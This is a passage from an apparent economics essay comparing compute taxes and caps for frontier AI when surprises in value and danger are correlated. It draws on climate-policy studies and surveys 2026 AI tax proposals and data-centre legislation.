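Learning the sign can be worth more than the advantage the slopes give the tax. At even odds between 3 and −3, the regulator should choose the tax, which is better by 150 on average. If research could reveal the sign first, the regulator would switch to the cap in half the cases and save 1,050 each time, or 525 on average.

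### Rare catastrophes

A spread ratio of ten is hard to reach in the base model because damage surprises would need a spread of 200, while expected marginal damage at 60 units is only 40. Unless frontier AI sometimes benefits outsiders, the surprises must be lopsided, with slightly less harm than expected most of the time and far more on rare occasions. For example, v could be +1,600 with a chance of 1 in 65 and −25 otherwise, giving an average of zero and a spread of 200.

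In this example, a correlation of only 0.0375 means that the catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance after good news about value and a 1.1 per cent chance after bad news. A regulator would need a reason to believe that the catastrophe is nearly twice as likely after good news, which is a substantial claim.

A cap beats a tax only if news that value is 20 higher also raises average marginal damage by more than 7.5 (0.375 × 20). If the catastrophe is rarer and worse, with the same average harm, the spread of damages is wider and a lower correlation is enough, but the 7.5 stays the same. Uncertainty about damage therefore does not favour a cap unless news about value also changes how much harm the regulator expects.

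Suppose u is +20 or −20 with equal odds. If marginal damage can never be negative, its average can fall by at most 25 after either kind of news, so k must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, which rules out values of 3 and −3. The tax loses by 350 when k is 1.25 and wins by 650 when k is −1.25, so the regulator must be 65 per cent sure that k is positive before choosing the cap, rather than 56 per cent.

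The limits on k are lopsided if value surprises are lopsided. Suppose u is +80 with a chance of 1 in 17 and −5 otherwise, which has the same variance as before. After a leap in value, danger can rise without limit but fall only to zero. k can then be as high as 5 but no lower than about −0.31, so the tax's advantage is at most 275. If the regulator is unsure whether k is 3 or −0.31, the cap is better once the chance that k is 3 reaches about 21 per cent. This pattern would fit developers whose products mostly disappoint a little and very occasionally leap ahead.

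Some distributions have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, because ever rarer and larger disasters keep adding to the average squared surprise. Neither the spread of damage surprises nor the correlation is then a finite number, but k still is if average damage is finite. To find k, the regulator only has to compare average marginal damage after good news with the average after bad news. An estimated correlation would tend towards zero as the record grew longer, because the largest disasters would inflate the measured spread, and the regulator could easily mistake this for independence. If average damage is infinite, the best tax is infinite and the best cap is zero, so both amount to a ban.

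### Surprises too large for the formula

The formula for comparing the tools still holds when damage surprises are large, but not when value surprises are. Suppose the value surprise u is +80 or −80 with equal odds. When u is −80, no unit is worth more than 20 to developers, so a tax of 40 stops all activity, whereas the formula gives −20 units. A cap of 60 has no effect in that case, because developers want only 20 units.

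The regulator can then set either tool by considering only the good news. If damage is as expected, a tax of 56 leads to exactly the right amount in both cases, 124 units after good news and none after bad. The best cap is 124 units, but after bad news it lets developers carry out 20 harmful units, for an average loss of 175. The formula, applied to the original tax and cap, would put the tax's advantage at 2,400.

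Goodkind and Coggins (2015), in *The Weitzman price corner*, studied industries that respond to a tax by cutting pollution completely or not at all. They found that these responses give the tax an extra advantage when marginal costs are very uncertain, and can change the recommendation from a cap to a tax.

Correlation can instead favour the cap. Suppose marginal damage is also 25 higher after the good news and 25 lower after the bad. The best tax is now 76, which still stops all activity after bad news, even though the first 16 units would then be worth having. The best cap is 104, which lets developers carry out 20 units after bad news. The cap is better by 75 on average, even though k is only 0.31 and the formula favours the tax by 400.

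### Curved damages and unknown thresholds

A cap has an obvious advantage when a catastrophe strikes at a known level of activity. Suppose that marginal damage is 0.25q, that passing 70 units also triggers a disaster costing 3,000, and that u is either +20 or −20. A cap of 70 avoids the disaster. A tax has to be 50 to hold developers to 70 units when u is +20, and it then cuts them to 30 when u is −20. The cap is better by 350 on average.

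If the regulator knows only that the disaster is equally likely to strike at any point between 0 and 120 units, each unit adds 25 to expected harm. Marginal damage is 25 + 0.25q, as in the base model, and the tax is better by 150. Correlation could make the cap better again. If good news about value narrowed the range to 0 to 80 units and bad news widened it to 0 to 240, marginal damage would shift by 12.5 each way. The shift ratio would be 0.625, and the cap would be better by 100.

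Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, found a similar smoothing effect in a model of the world economy and climate. He then assumed a known danger point at three degrees of warming, the more favourable case for a cap, and varied how sharply damage rises beyond it. When damage rose with the square of warming, the best tax was worth $138 billion and the best cap $20 billion. When it rose with the twelfth power, four degrees was enough to wreck the economy. Each policy was then worth more than $34 trillion, and the cap was worth about $600 billion more than the tax, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

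The cap outperformed the tax only when damages were steep enough for six degrees of warming to destroy nearly half of world output, and its advantage never exceeded 10 per cent. The advantage was small partly because either tool prevented most of the catastrophe. It was also small because a limit on emissions does not fix the temperature, so the regulator has to set the limit low enough to allow for an unusually sensitive climate. A limit on compute has the same weakness, since it does not fix the amount of harm AI causes.

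Pizer's comparison depends on how steeply damages rise, so it doesn't estimate what a strong correlation would add. But it suggests that when damages could be ruinous, having either a tax or a cap may matter far more than which one the regulator chooses.

### A regulator without probabilities

Every calculation so far assumes the regulator knows the probability of each surprise. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, asks what happens when scientific knowledge doesn't support a single probability distribution. His regulator has a set of plausible distributions for the cost of cutting carbon emissions and another set for damages. For each policy, the regulator finds the highest expected total of costs and damages across both sets, then chooses the policy with the lowest such figure.

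If each set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary comparison of averages. At the other extreme, the regulator knows only upper and lower limits on costs and on the slope of the marginal cost curve. Hill proves that permits are then never worse than a tax, whatever the uncertainty about damages.

The proof starts from the highest cost curve that the evidence allows. A well-chosen tax and a well-chosen cap lead to the same emissions on that curve, so the tax cannot have a better worst case than the cap. But the tax must also be judged on curves that follow the highest one for a while and then flatten out. For frontier AI, a flat stretch would mean that many units are worth almost the same to developers. Suppose that 20 of the 60 units are worth just under 40 each. A tax of 40 eliminates all 20, which costs developers nearly 800 and prevents only 750 of harm. A cap of 60 allows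 them.

Permits are strictly better if the tax leaves the amount of abatement uncertain and

b > f<sub>min</sub> × f / (f − f<sub>min</sub>),

where b and f are now the slopes of the worst-case damage and cost curves, and f<sub>min</sub> is the lowest slope that the evidence allows for the cost curve. With b at 0.25 and f at 1, as in the base model, this holds whenever f<sub>min</sub> is below 0.2. If the regulator knows only that the slope is positive, f<sub>min</sub> is zero and permits always win.

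Hill argues that climate science is in roughly this position. He contacted 14 of the 16 lead authors for the relevant chapter of the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, and five replied. The lead author responsible for the section on abatement costs did not believe there were any established results on the slope. Nobody has a firm estimate of the slope for frontier AI either, because the available data only loosely constrain how demand responds to price.

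A second theorem covers regulators who only partly know the probabilities. It adds an ordinary risk term, which can favour a tax, to an uncertainty term, which favours a cap when the slope of the cost curve is poorly known. In the base model, the risk term favours the tax by 150. If f<sub>min</sub> is zero, the uncertainty term is ε²/8, where ε measures how far apart the plausible distributions place average activity under the tax. The cap is then sure to be better once ε passes about 35 units, more than half the regulator's target of 60.

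These results do not depend on correlation. Hill's regulator looks for the worst distribution of costs and the worst distribution of damages separately, without considering whether high costs and high damages tend to occur together. Hill's case for permits depends on ignorance about the cost curve, so it would hold even if k were negative. Someone who believes that high costs and high damages often occur together has a separate argument for a cap.

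### Whether the worst case is too cautious

A regulator could apply the same caution to k itself. In the base model, the total value of activity to developers minus the harm to others averages 2,250 under the cap, whatever k is, because the cap keeps activity constant. Under the tax, it averages 2,400 − 400k. If k could be anywhere from −3 to 3, the average under the tax could be anywhere from 1,200 to 3,600, so a regulator who looks only at the worst case would choose the cap.

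Choosing the cap to guard against an unlikely case can waste a great deal. If the regulator thought k had a 90 per cent chance of being −3 and a 10 per cent chance of being 3, the tax would yield 3,360 on average, 1,110 more than the cap. Pizer's simulations show the same kind of loss, since guarding against an unusually sensitive climate means cutting emissions too much in most possible futures.

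Some cautious criteria favour the tax. A regulator might minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap in value between the chosen tool and the one that turns out to be better. The largest regret is 1,050 with the tax and 1,350 with the cap. A regulator might instead want to be sure of improving on having no rule. The tax is worth 1,000 more than no rule at every k, while the cap is worth 350 less than no rule when k is −3.

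Hill tests how much his result depends on caution by giving some weight to the best case as well as the worst. A cap is still typically better if the weight on the worst case is high enough, but with little aversion to uncertainty neither tool is consistently better. If k could be anywhere from −3 to 3, the cap is better only when the weight on the worst case exceeds about 0.56. The same threshold applies to the probability of a positive k, so a regulator who thinks k is equally likely to be positive or negative need be only slightly more concerned about the worst case than the best to prefer the cap.

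## When a surprise lasts

A regulator who is unsure of the sign of k can partly infer it from how long surprises last. Most of the joint surprises considered so far had a cause, such as sunshine or a more capable model, that changed value and danger together. Karp and Traeger found that, for carbon dioxide, a joint surprise needs no such cause. If both the pollution and a surprise about the cost of cutting emissions last, the surprise itself shifts the damage curve.

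### How clean technology makes today's emissions less harmful

Suppose engineers unexpectedly find a much cheaper way to store solar power. Power companies can now cut a tonne of carbon dioxide more cheaply, so u is negative. The method will still work in thirty years, so future emissions will be lower than expected and less carbon dioxide will build up. A tonne emitted today will still be warming the planet then, but it will add to less warming than expected. Because each additional degree does more harm than the last, the tonne's total harm is smaller than the regulator thought, and v is negative too. A technology that performed worse than expected would raise both u and v.

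Marginal damage here means the harm one tonne does over all later years, discounted to today, which climate economists call the social cost of carbon. It shifts only if the technology lasts, the pollution lasts and harm rises more than in proportion to the accumulated amount. Unless all three conditions hold, k is zero. When they do hold, the correlation is perfect, because a single surprise moves both curves.

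### The criterion for lasting surprises

In the model, the regulator sets a tax or cap for one period, learns about the technology from how firms respond, and then sets the next one. The tax does better if

R < 1/β − 2µ/α.

R is the slope of the social cost of carbon with respect to the carbon stock, divided by the slope of the marginal private benefit curve. The discount factor β is today's value of one dollar next period. A one-unit technology surprise shifts next period's social cost of carbon by µ, and firms adopt a share α of the new technology in the current period.

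Multiplying both sides by β gives the one-period rule again, with βR as the slope ratio and βµ/α as k. The one-period rule leaves k open, whereas the dynamic model supplies a value for it. Writing s for βR, and substituting Karp and Traeger's formula for µ, we get

k = ms / (α(1 − m + s)),

where m is the discount factor multiplied by the share of the pollution, and the share of the technology surprise, that survive from one period to the next.

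For carbon, s is about 0.014 with five-year periods, so the slope rule alone would strongly favour a tax. But m is about 0.93, which makes k about 0.15 even if firms adopt the whole technology at once. The technology lowers emissions in every later period, and these reductions add up, so the damage curve shifts noticeably even though it is almost flat.

### Slow adoption

Firms rarely adopt a new technology all at once. If a quarter of the eventual adoption happens within five years, the cost of cutting emissions falls by only a quarter of its eventual fall in that time. The social cost of carbon already reflects the full adoption to come, so k is four times as large, or about 0.61.

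At an adoption share of about 0.15, k reaches 1 and the cap is exactly right. With slower adoption, good news about clean technology raises the best level of emissions today, because cutting a tonne now is only slightly cheaper, while later cuts will be so cheap that a tonne emitted today does much less harm.

Using data on green patents and emissions, Karp and Traeger estimate that firms adopt about 30 per cent of an innovation within five years. Their baseline uses a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and assumes that two degrees of warming costs about 1 per cent of world output. The table shows the k implied by their parameters and the tool they find better in each case.

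| Scenario | Break-even k | Full adoption within five years | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.15 (tax) | 0.30 (tax) | 0.61 (cap) |
| Stronger warming per tonne | 0.49 | 0.26 (tax) | 0.52 (cap) | 1.04 (cap) |
| Steeper damage | 0.47 | 0.38 (tax) | 0.77 (cap) | 1.54 (cap) |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.52 (cap) | 1.04 (cap) | 2.07 (cap) |

At the estimated adoption share of 30 per cent, a tax and a cap are almost equally good in the baseline, and a cap is better in the other three scenarios. If the discount rate is lowered to 0.5 per cent, a cap is better in every scenario, however fast firms adopt, because harm in later years counts for more. In the baseline with full adoption, however, its advantage is small, with k at 0.50 and the break-even value at 0.49.

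In the table's baseline with full adoption, the expected loss under a cap is about 26 times the loss under a tax, but with a quarter adopted it is about 0.4 times. Karp and Traeger claim that the case for taxing carbon dioxide is much weaker than economists had thought, not that caps are always better.

### Why earlier studies favoured taxes

Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, had found a large advantage for taxes. They multiplied the slope of one year's damage curve by two factors, one for how long the pollution lasts and one for how long cost surprises last. For carbon dioxide, the first factor was about 25. Even so, one year's damage curve would have had to be 7,300 times steeper for a cap to do as well as a tax over a single year.

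The second factor matters more the longer a rule stays in place. If cost surprises last, a tax pushes emissions in the same direction year after year, so the errors build up in the atmosphere instead of cancelling out. Over 40 years, a damage curve 360 times steeper would have been enough to make caps perform as well as taxes. Newell and Pizer assumed that four fifths of a cost surprise carries over from each year to the next. They left out any correlation between costs and damages, but suspected in a footnote that a positive one would favour caps.

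Their regulator chose the whole path of taxes or caps at the start. Karp and Zhang (2005), in *Regulation of Stock Externalities with Correlated Abatement Costs*, also considered a regulator who learns about costs and adjusts the policy. For parameter values common in global warming studies, taxes still did better than caps, whether or not the regulator adjusted and however strongly costs were correlated over time.

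Karp and Traeger give three reasons for their different result. They include slow adoption, which earlier models omitted. They treat warming as proportional to all past emissions, so the pollution stock never decays. They also consider only technology surprises, which they assume are permanent, and leave out business cycles, whose effects fade.

The value of k depends heavily on the assumption that the surprise is permanent. In the baseline with full adoption, k falls from 0.15 to about 0.07 if the surprise fades by 2 per cent a year. If it fades by a fifth each year, as in Newell and Pizer's calculation, k is only about 0.006. A regulator therefore has to know whether a surprise is a lasting discovery or a temporary change in costs.

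Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate*, show why this matters using the example of a fixed emissions budget spread over several years. If cutting emissions is unexpectedly expensive for one year only, firms should emit more that year and less later. A tax encourages this, but a yearly cap prevents it. If the extra cost is permanent, the value of saving part of the budget for later rises as much as the value of using it now, which corresponds to a k of 1. Delaying cuts then saves no money, so the best yearly amounts stay the same and a cap can fix them in advance.

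The newer result also weakens a rule of thumb for choosing between a tax and a cap by how strict the best policy is. Newell and Pizer concluded that a tax was generally better wherever the best policy cut emissions by less than about 40 per cent, reasoning that damages steep enough to favour a cap would also call for deep cuts. In Karp and Traeger's baseline, the best cut is about 27 per cent, yet a cap is better if adoption is slow. The cap's advantage there comes from the shift in the damage curve, so the curve doesn't need to be steep.

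### Harms from AI that build up

The same mechanism could apply to AI, although this is an analogy and not a published result. A lasting gain in capability makes frontier AI more valuable both this year and in later years, so future activity rises. If harms build up and get worse as they do, that rise makes an extra unit of activity today more dangerous.

Some harms from AI persist. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and insecure code written by an AI system can stay in use for years. It is less clear that these harms get worse as they accumulate. They might if, for example, the people who repair software could handle a few insecure systems but fell behind as the number grew.

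Suppose each unit of activity leaves a hazard that lasts ten years. Every other accumulated unit adds 0.025 a year to the harm from that hazard, or 0.25 over ten years, which matches the slope of the damage curve in the base model. A lasting capability gain raises the value of a unit by 20, and developers carry out 8 more units a year than expected, even though the regulator resets the rule every year. The accumulated total is 8 units higher than expected after one year and 80 higher after ten. Without discounting, the harm from one more unit today rises by 0.025 × (8 + 16 + … + 80), or 11.

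This gives a k of 0.55, and the cap is better by 70. The tax and the cap would tie if developers added about 5.5 units a year instead of 8.

Slow adoption strengthens the effect. If customers use only half the gain in the first year, a unit is worth only 10 more to developers that year. Activity later grows by the same amount, so today's unit still does 11 more harm, and k doubles to 1.1. Under the tax, developers expand from 60 units to 70, although the best level has fallen slightly below 60. The cap is better by about 73, hardly more than before, because the higher k applies to a smaller surprise. A regulator who judged the gain by first-year sales would see only half of it.

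Activity in other countries can add to the build-up. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) extends the carbon model to two groups of countries, only one of which has a climate policy. The same technology surprises reach both groups, and the larger the unregulated group, the stronger the case for a cap in the regulated one. The paper is an early draft, but the same reasoning applies to a training method that spreads abroad. Foreign developers would use it to do more, and if their harms added to the same total, each unit at home would become more dangerous.

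The effect is much weaker if old hazards fade. Karp and Traeger's formula has no ten-year limit. With the base model's slope ratio of 0.25, a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and immediate adoption, it gives a k of 0.91 if the hazards never fade, 0.42 if a fifth of them disappear each year and 0.16 if half do. The cap is better only if less than about 23 per cent disappears each year. Frontier models may well become obsolete faster than that. A model that helps attackers this year may no longer do so next year, once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find or better models are freely available.

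Accumulation can even make k negative. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, a second one like it may add little harm. So if a lasting gain led to the release of more such models later, releasing one today would do less lasting harm.

### Catastrophes that end the future

A catastrophe that ended the future would leave no later years in which harm could build up. Suppose each unit of activity adds a tiny probability of such a catastrophe. Its marginal damage is that probability multiplied by the value of the future. If each future year is worth y, the discount rate is r and the yearly risk of a later catastrophe is h, the future is worth

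y/(r + h).

With r at 2 per cent and h at 1 per cent, this is 33.3y. A lasting capability gain that doubled h would reduce it to 25y. A catastrophe today would then destroy less on average, because the future would be less likely to last anyway. If all marginal damage is of this kind, it falls by a quarter, from 40 to 30. If the gain also raises value by 20, k is −0.5 and the tax is better by 350.

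The same gain might also make future years better. If y rises by half, the future is worth 37.5 times the original y, and marginal damage rises to 45. That makes k 0.25, but the tax is still better by 50. The cap would be better only if y rose by more than about 58 per cent.

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) helps estimate how much y might rise, because it combines growth and existential risk in one calculation. In its simplest version, society decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow but might kill everyone. Running it a little longer is worthwhile if the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose growth is 10 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Another year then brings a gain of 10 per cent and an expected loss of 6 per cent. But life becomes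 more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer, and with these numbers society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that point comes after 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction by then. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it comes after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

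These assumptions also limit how far growth can raise y, measured in today's money. In the first case, y rises by half only if future consumption is about 20 times as high. In the second, y can never rise by more than a sixth. In that case, doubling h would leave the future worth at most 29.2y, so today's marginal damage would fall however fast the economy grew. Longer or healthier lives could raise y by more.

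These figures are based on a fixed probability that a unit of activity today causes the catastrophe. If the capability gain also raises that probability by a third, marginal damage returns to 40 even with h doubled and y unchanged. Any larger increase makes k positive.

Good news about safety can work in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, cheaper safeguards made each unit worth 10 more to developers and reduced its harm from 40 to 32, so k was −0.8. Suppose all of that harm is a risk of ending the future, and the new method also halves the later yearly risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The future is then worth 40y instead of 33.3y, which raises the remaining harm from 32 to 38.4. Harm per unit has now fallen by only 1.6, so k is −0.16 and the tax keeps a smaller advantage.

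A low discount rate strengthens both the case for a cap and the case for a tax. It favours a cap when harms build up over many years, as they do for carbon. But with r at 0.5 per cent, raising h from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the value of the future by 40 per cent instead of 25, which favours a tax. A regulator who cares a lot about the distant future therefore has more reason to find out which of the two kinds of harm a unit of frontier AI mainly adds to.

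## Adjustable caps and the proposals made for AI

A regulator can also set a cap that moves with the permit price. In the base model, if the number of permits is fixed at 60, good news that raises value by 20 pushes their price from 40 to 60. The regulator could then sell more permits, leave the number alone or withdraw some. The right response depends on the shift ratio k, because the event that raised the price has probably changed the danger too.

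### How many permits to sell at each price

A permit supply schedule sets in advance how many permits are on sale at each price. A tax is a schedule with unlimited permits at one price, and a fixed cap is a schedule with the same number of permits at every price.

After a surprise of u, the best level of activity changes by u(1 − k)/(b + f), as shown earlier. The permit price equals the value of the last permitted unit. The surprise raises that value by u, and each extra unit of activity lowers it by f. The price therefore changes by

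u − fu(1 − k)/(b + f) = u(b + fk)/(b + f).

Dividing the change in activity by the change in price gives the slope of the best schedule, which is the number of permits to add each time the price rises by 1:

(1 − k)/(b + fk).

| Shift ratio (k) | Permits added per rise of 1 in price | Best activity after good news of 20 | Permit price at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | unlimited (a tax) | 80 | 40 |
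| 0 | 4 | 76 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 68 | 52 |
| 1 | 0 (a fixed cap) | 60 | 60 |
| 1.5 | −0.29 | 52 | 68 |

When k is zero, the best schedule is the marginal damage curve. Developers buy permits until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so the price equals the harm allowed by the last permit they buy. When k is positive, a higher price is also a sign that the damage curve has moved up, so the regulator should add fewer permits in response than it would if k were zero.

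Above k = 1, the regulator should withdraw permits as their price rises. At k = 1.5, if the price jumped from 40 to 60, the regulator would take back 8 permits, pushing the price to 68. Developers would see it making permits scarcer just when they were most expensive. After bad news, it would add 8 permits as the price fell.

The schedule cannot remove every error, because the permit price reveals value but gives only partial evidence of danger. With the two coins that agree three times in four, the schedule for k = 0.5 still loses 120 on average, compared with 160 for the fixed cap and 210 for the tax.

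It also matters that developers see the whole schedule before they bid. Suppose the regulator instead reacts to the last price, starting from a price of 60. At k = 0.5 it would issue 73 permits, the price would fall to 47, and it would cut back to 64 permits, gradually settling at 68. At k = 0 it would issue 140 permits, more than developers want even at a price of zero. The permits would become worthless, and under the schedule the regulator would then issue none. In this model, these adjustments settle only if k is above 0.375, the same value at which a fixed cap starts to beat a tax.

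Using the wrong k can make an adjustable cap worse than a fixed one. A regulator who assumes that k is zero lets activity rise to 76 units after good news. If k is actually 0.5, the best level is 68, so the cap has moved twice as far as it should and the loss is 40, the same as under a fixed cap. If k is 1.5, the loss is 360, compared with 40 under a fixed cap.

### Price ceilings

Few regulators publish a full schedule. A simpler arrangement is a price ceiling, under which the regulator promises to sell extra permits at a set price to anyone who wants them. This protects firms if restraint costs more than expected. Suppose the regulator caps activity at 60 units but sells extra permits for 50 each. After good news of 20, developers buy 10 extra permits and activity rises to 70.

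| Shift ratio (k) | Best activity | Loss under a fixed cap of 60 | Loss with a ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 160 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 40 | 202.5 |

The ceiling helps as long as k is below about 0.69. At k = 1.5, the 10 extra units are worth 550 to developers but do about 710 of harm. The ceiling adds activity when it is most dangerous. A price floor, under which the regulator withdraws permits when their price falls too low, has a similar fault because it removes activity when each unit does the least harm.

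A regulator who chooses the cap and the ceiling together can do better. If value can only be 20 higher or 20 lower and k is 0.5, a cap of 52 with a ceiling price of 52 produces the right level of activity in both cases. If value is lower, the cap holds activity at 52. If it is higher, developers buy extra permits at the ceiling price until activity reaches 68. But no ceiling can help when k is above 1, because the best policy is then to issue fewer permits when the price is high, and a ceiling can only add them.

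Stranlund studied such combinations of permit trading and price controls and found that correlated uncertainty affects both how the regulator should design them and how well they perform. He also found that flat damages no longer guarantee that a simple tax is best, and the supply schedule shows why. If b is zero and k is 0.5, the best schedule adds only one permit for each rise of 1 in price, whereas a tax allows unlimited permits.

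### Caps tied to an index

A cap can also follow something other than the permit price. When the United States phased lead out of petrol, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the total amount of lead allowed rose and fell with petrol sales. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, compared such indexed caps with fixed ones, using a model like Weitzman's with an extra variable, the index, that firms and the regulator both observe once the surprise has happened. The index is useful only if it is known in time for firms to act on it.

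Their test compares the percentage variation in the index with that in the best quantity. An indexed cap beats a fixed one if the ratio of the first to the second is less than about twice the correlation between the index and the best quantity. The factor is two because, as in the example of the wrong k, a cap that moves twice as far as it should loses all the benefit of moving. When they applied the test to national carbon limits tied to economic output, indexing was better for some countries and worse for others.

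Newell and Pizer left uncertainty about damage out of their main model, but noted in a footnote that the case for a fixed cap is stronger if the index tends to be high when restraint is most valuable. Suppose the cap on frontier AI equals 60 per cent of an index of developers' total computing capacity. Good news of 20 raises the index from 100 to 120 and the cap from 60 units to 72. At k = 0.5 the best level is 68, and the indexed cap loses 10 while the fixed cap loses 40. At k = 1.5 the best level is 52, and the indexed cap loses 250. The two caps lose the same amount at k = 0.625.

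An index of danger would work better than an index of size when k is high. Suppose the regulator could measure the surprise in marginal damage, perhaps from tests of dangerous skills, but not the surprise in value. In the two-coin example, it should cut the cap by 8 units after a damage surprise of 20. The cut would be 16 if value and damage were independent, but it is smaller here because high damage is also a sign that each unit is worth more. The danger-indexed cap loses 120 on average, the same as the schedule based on permit prices. A cap that responded to both the permit price and the danger measure would lose nothing in this model, though no real test measures danger that well.

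### What permit prices can reveal about danger

So far, the permit price has reflected only value. It can also reflect danger if developers can save permits for later. Suppose developers learn that marginal damage will be 20 higher this year and next, but the regulator learns this only at the end of this year. The best level of activity is then 44 units, where the last unit is worth 56. Developers expect the regulator to tighten next year's cap until permits cost 56, so (ignoring interest) they won't use a permit now on anything worth less. They stop at 44 units and save the other 16 permits, which the regulator takes into account when it sets next year's cap. Under a tax of 40, they would have carried out all 60 units.

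*The Informational Role of Emission Markets* (Lemoine, 2026) credits Pizer and Prest (2020) with showing that permits reach the best outcome in this way when private firms know the damage perfectly. Lemoine's own model gives traders only noisy signals about damage and adds other traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The permit price then reflects the damage only partly and also moves with the unrelated trades, which makes restraint more expensive on average.

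Permits can still do better than a tax. Lemoine assumes that each unit of pollution does the same harm, the case in which Weitzman's rule always favours a tax. He finds that permits do better if the abatement cost curve is flat enough, or at any slope if damage is very uncertain or the traders' hints are precise. The cost curve is known in his model, so his argument for permits is separate from Stavins's. It depends on firms having information about future policy that reflects something the regulator doesn't yet know about damage.

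AI developers may well be in that position, since they test their own models first. But this makes a jump in the permit price harder to interpret. A regulator who attributes the jump to higher value might release extra permits when developers were in fact saving them because of bad news about safety. In the example above, a price ceiling of 50 would stop the price from reaching 56. Developers would then carry out 50 units instead of 44 and buy as many extra permits as they could to use or sell the following year.

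### Taxes aimed at revenue and jobs

Most of the AI taxes now under discussion have little to do with dangerous capabilities. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), published by ITIF, an American technology think tank that opposes such taxes, traces the idea of a compute tax to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax. Gates worried that machines would displace workers and shrink the tax base. ITIF says supporters of a compute tax now have two aims, to slow AI's rise and to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages.

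The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax. In the base model, they conflict only above a tax of 50, which raises the most revenue (2,500). The tax of 40 that matches marginal damage raises 2,400. The conflict would start at a lower tax if buyers responded more strongly to price. The Tax Policy Center also points out that a compute tax raises less as training becomes more efficient, though this is true only if that efficiency leads developers to buy less compute.

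Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed case for a token tax, in *Position*. They propose a percentage surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, which the cloud company running the model would help to audit. They aim to protect government revenue, living standards and poorer countries, where people use AI but few companies develop it. They would tax only final consumers, not businesses, so that the tax does not discourage AI development. They rate a tax on computing operations as a higher risk to innovation than a token tax, but a regulator worried about frontier training could prefer the tax on computing operations for that reason.

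A percentage tax also differs from a fixed charge because the tax per unit falls when production costs fall. Suppose a unit of compute costs 60 to produce and customers pay that price. The 10 per cent rate in an example from Irwin and colleagues adds 6, which lowers activity from 100 units to 94. A rate of about 67 per cent would lower it to 60. If production costs then fell unexpectedly from 60 to 50, the tax per unit would fall from 40 to 33, and activity would rise to about 77 units. The best level would be 68. The loss in this case is 47 under the percentage tax, 2.5 under the fixed charge and 40 under the cap, so a cap can do better than a percentage tax even when k is zero.

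Much of Anthropic's unexpected growth in early 2026 came from companies using the programming tool, so the exemption for businesses would have left that growth untaxed.

In Congress, Representative Greg Casar has proposed an excise tax on tokens. The revenue would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A co-sponsor quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* says the bill would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead impose a one-time tax, paid in company shares that would go into a public fund. A one-time tax does not charge for further activity, so it would not restrain developers after a surprise about either costs or dangers.

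Other proposals tax data centres. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on data centres' gross revenue, at a rate still to be decided, and Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a rate of 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Moreno would tax away the value of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data centre. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists these and many other options. Its summary of what they could achieve covers revenue, the costs data centres impose on their neighbours, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power, but not catastrophic risk.

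Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood likewise treat compute and token taxes as a question of public finance in Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026). They want governments to distinguish final AI services from investment in productive capital. A tax limited to final services would not cover a training run, which is an investment, however dangerous the resulting model.

If the aim is revenue, auctioned permits deserve more attention than they have received. In the base model, a tax of 40 raises 3,200 after good news about value and 1,600 after bad news. If the regulator auctions the permits after the news, a cap of 60 raises 3,600 after good news and 1,200 after bad. Both average 2,400. If AI displaces the most workers when it is most valuable, the cap raises more money when workers need it most and also keeps activity from growing.

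### What had become law by December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that affects data centres, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that regulators will require new data centres either to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources. This makes developers bear a cost that other electricity customers might otherwise pay. It does not tax or limit compute, and the charge would not depend on how dangerous a model is.

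The law also speeds up approval for energy and infrastructure projects, which the administration expects to allow more data centres. A shortage of data centre capacity, like the chip shortage, acts as a temporary cap. If the law shortens this shortage, developers will be able to expand sooner after learning that AI is more valuable than expected, whether or not it has also become more dangerous.

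The federal taxes on data-centre revenue were still proposals in late November. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin doubts that Wyden's package will pass as drafted, but thinks Congress may well remove some of the industry's tax breaks. Virginia's lawmakers had already approved their state tax on data-centre electricity.

Local limits have also been popular. Akin reports that voters favoured restricting data-centre development in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in November. These restrictions limit quantity, but each covers only one area, so a developer can respond to good news by building elsewhere.

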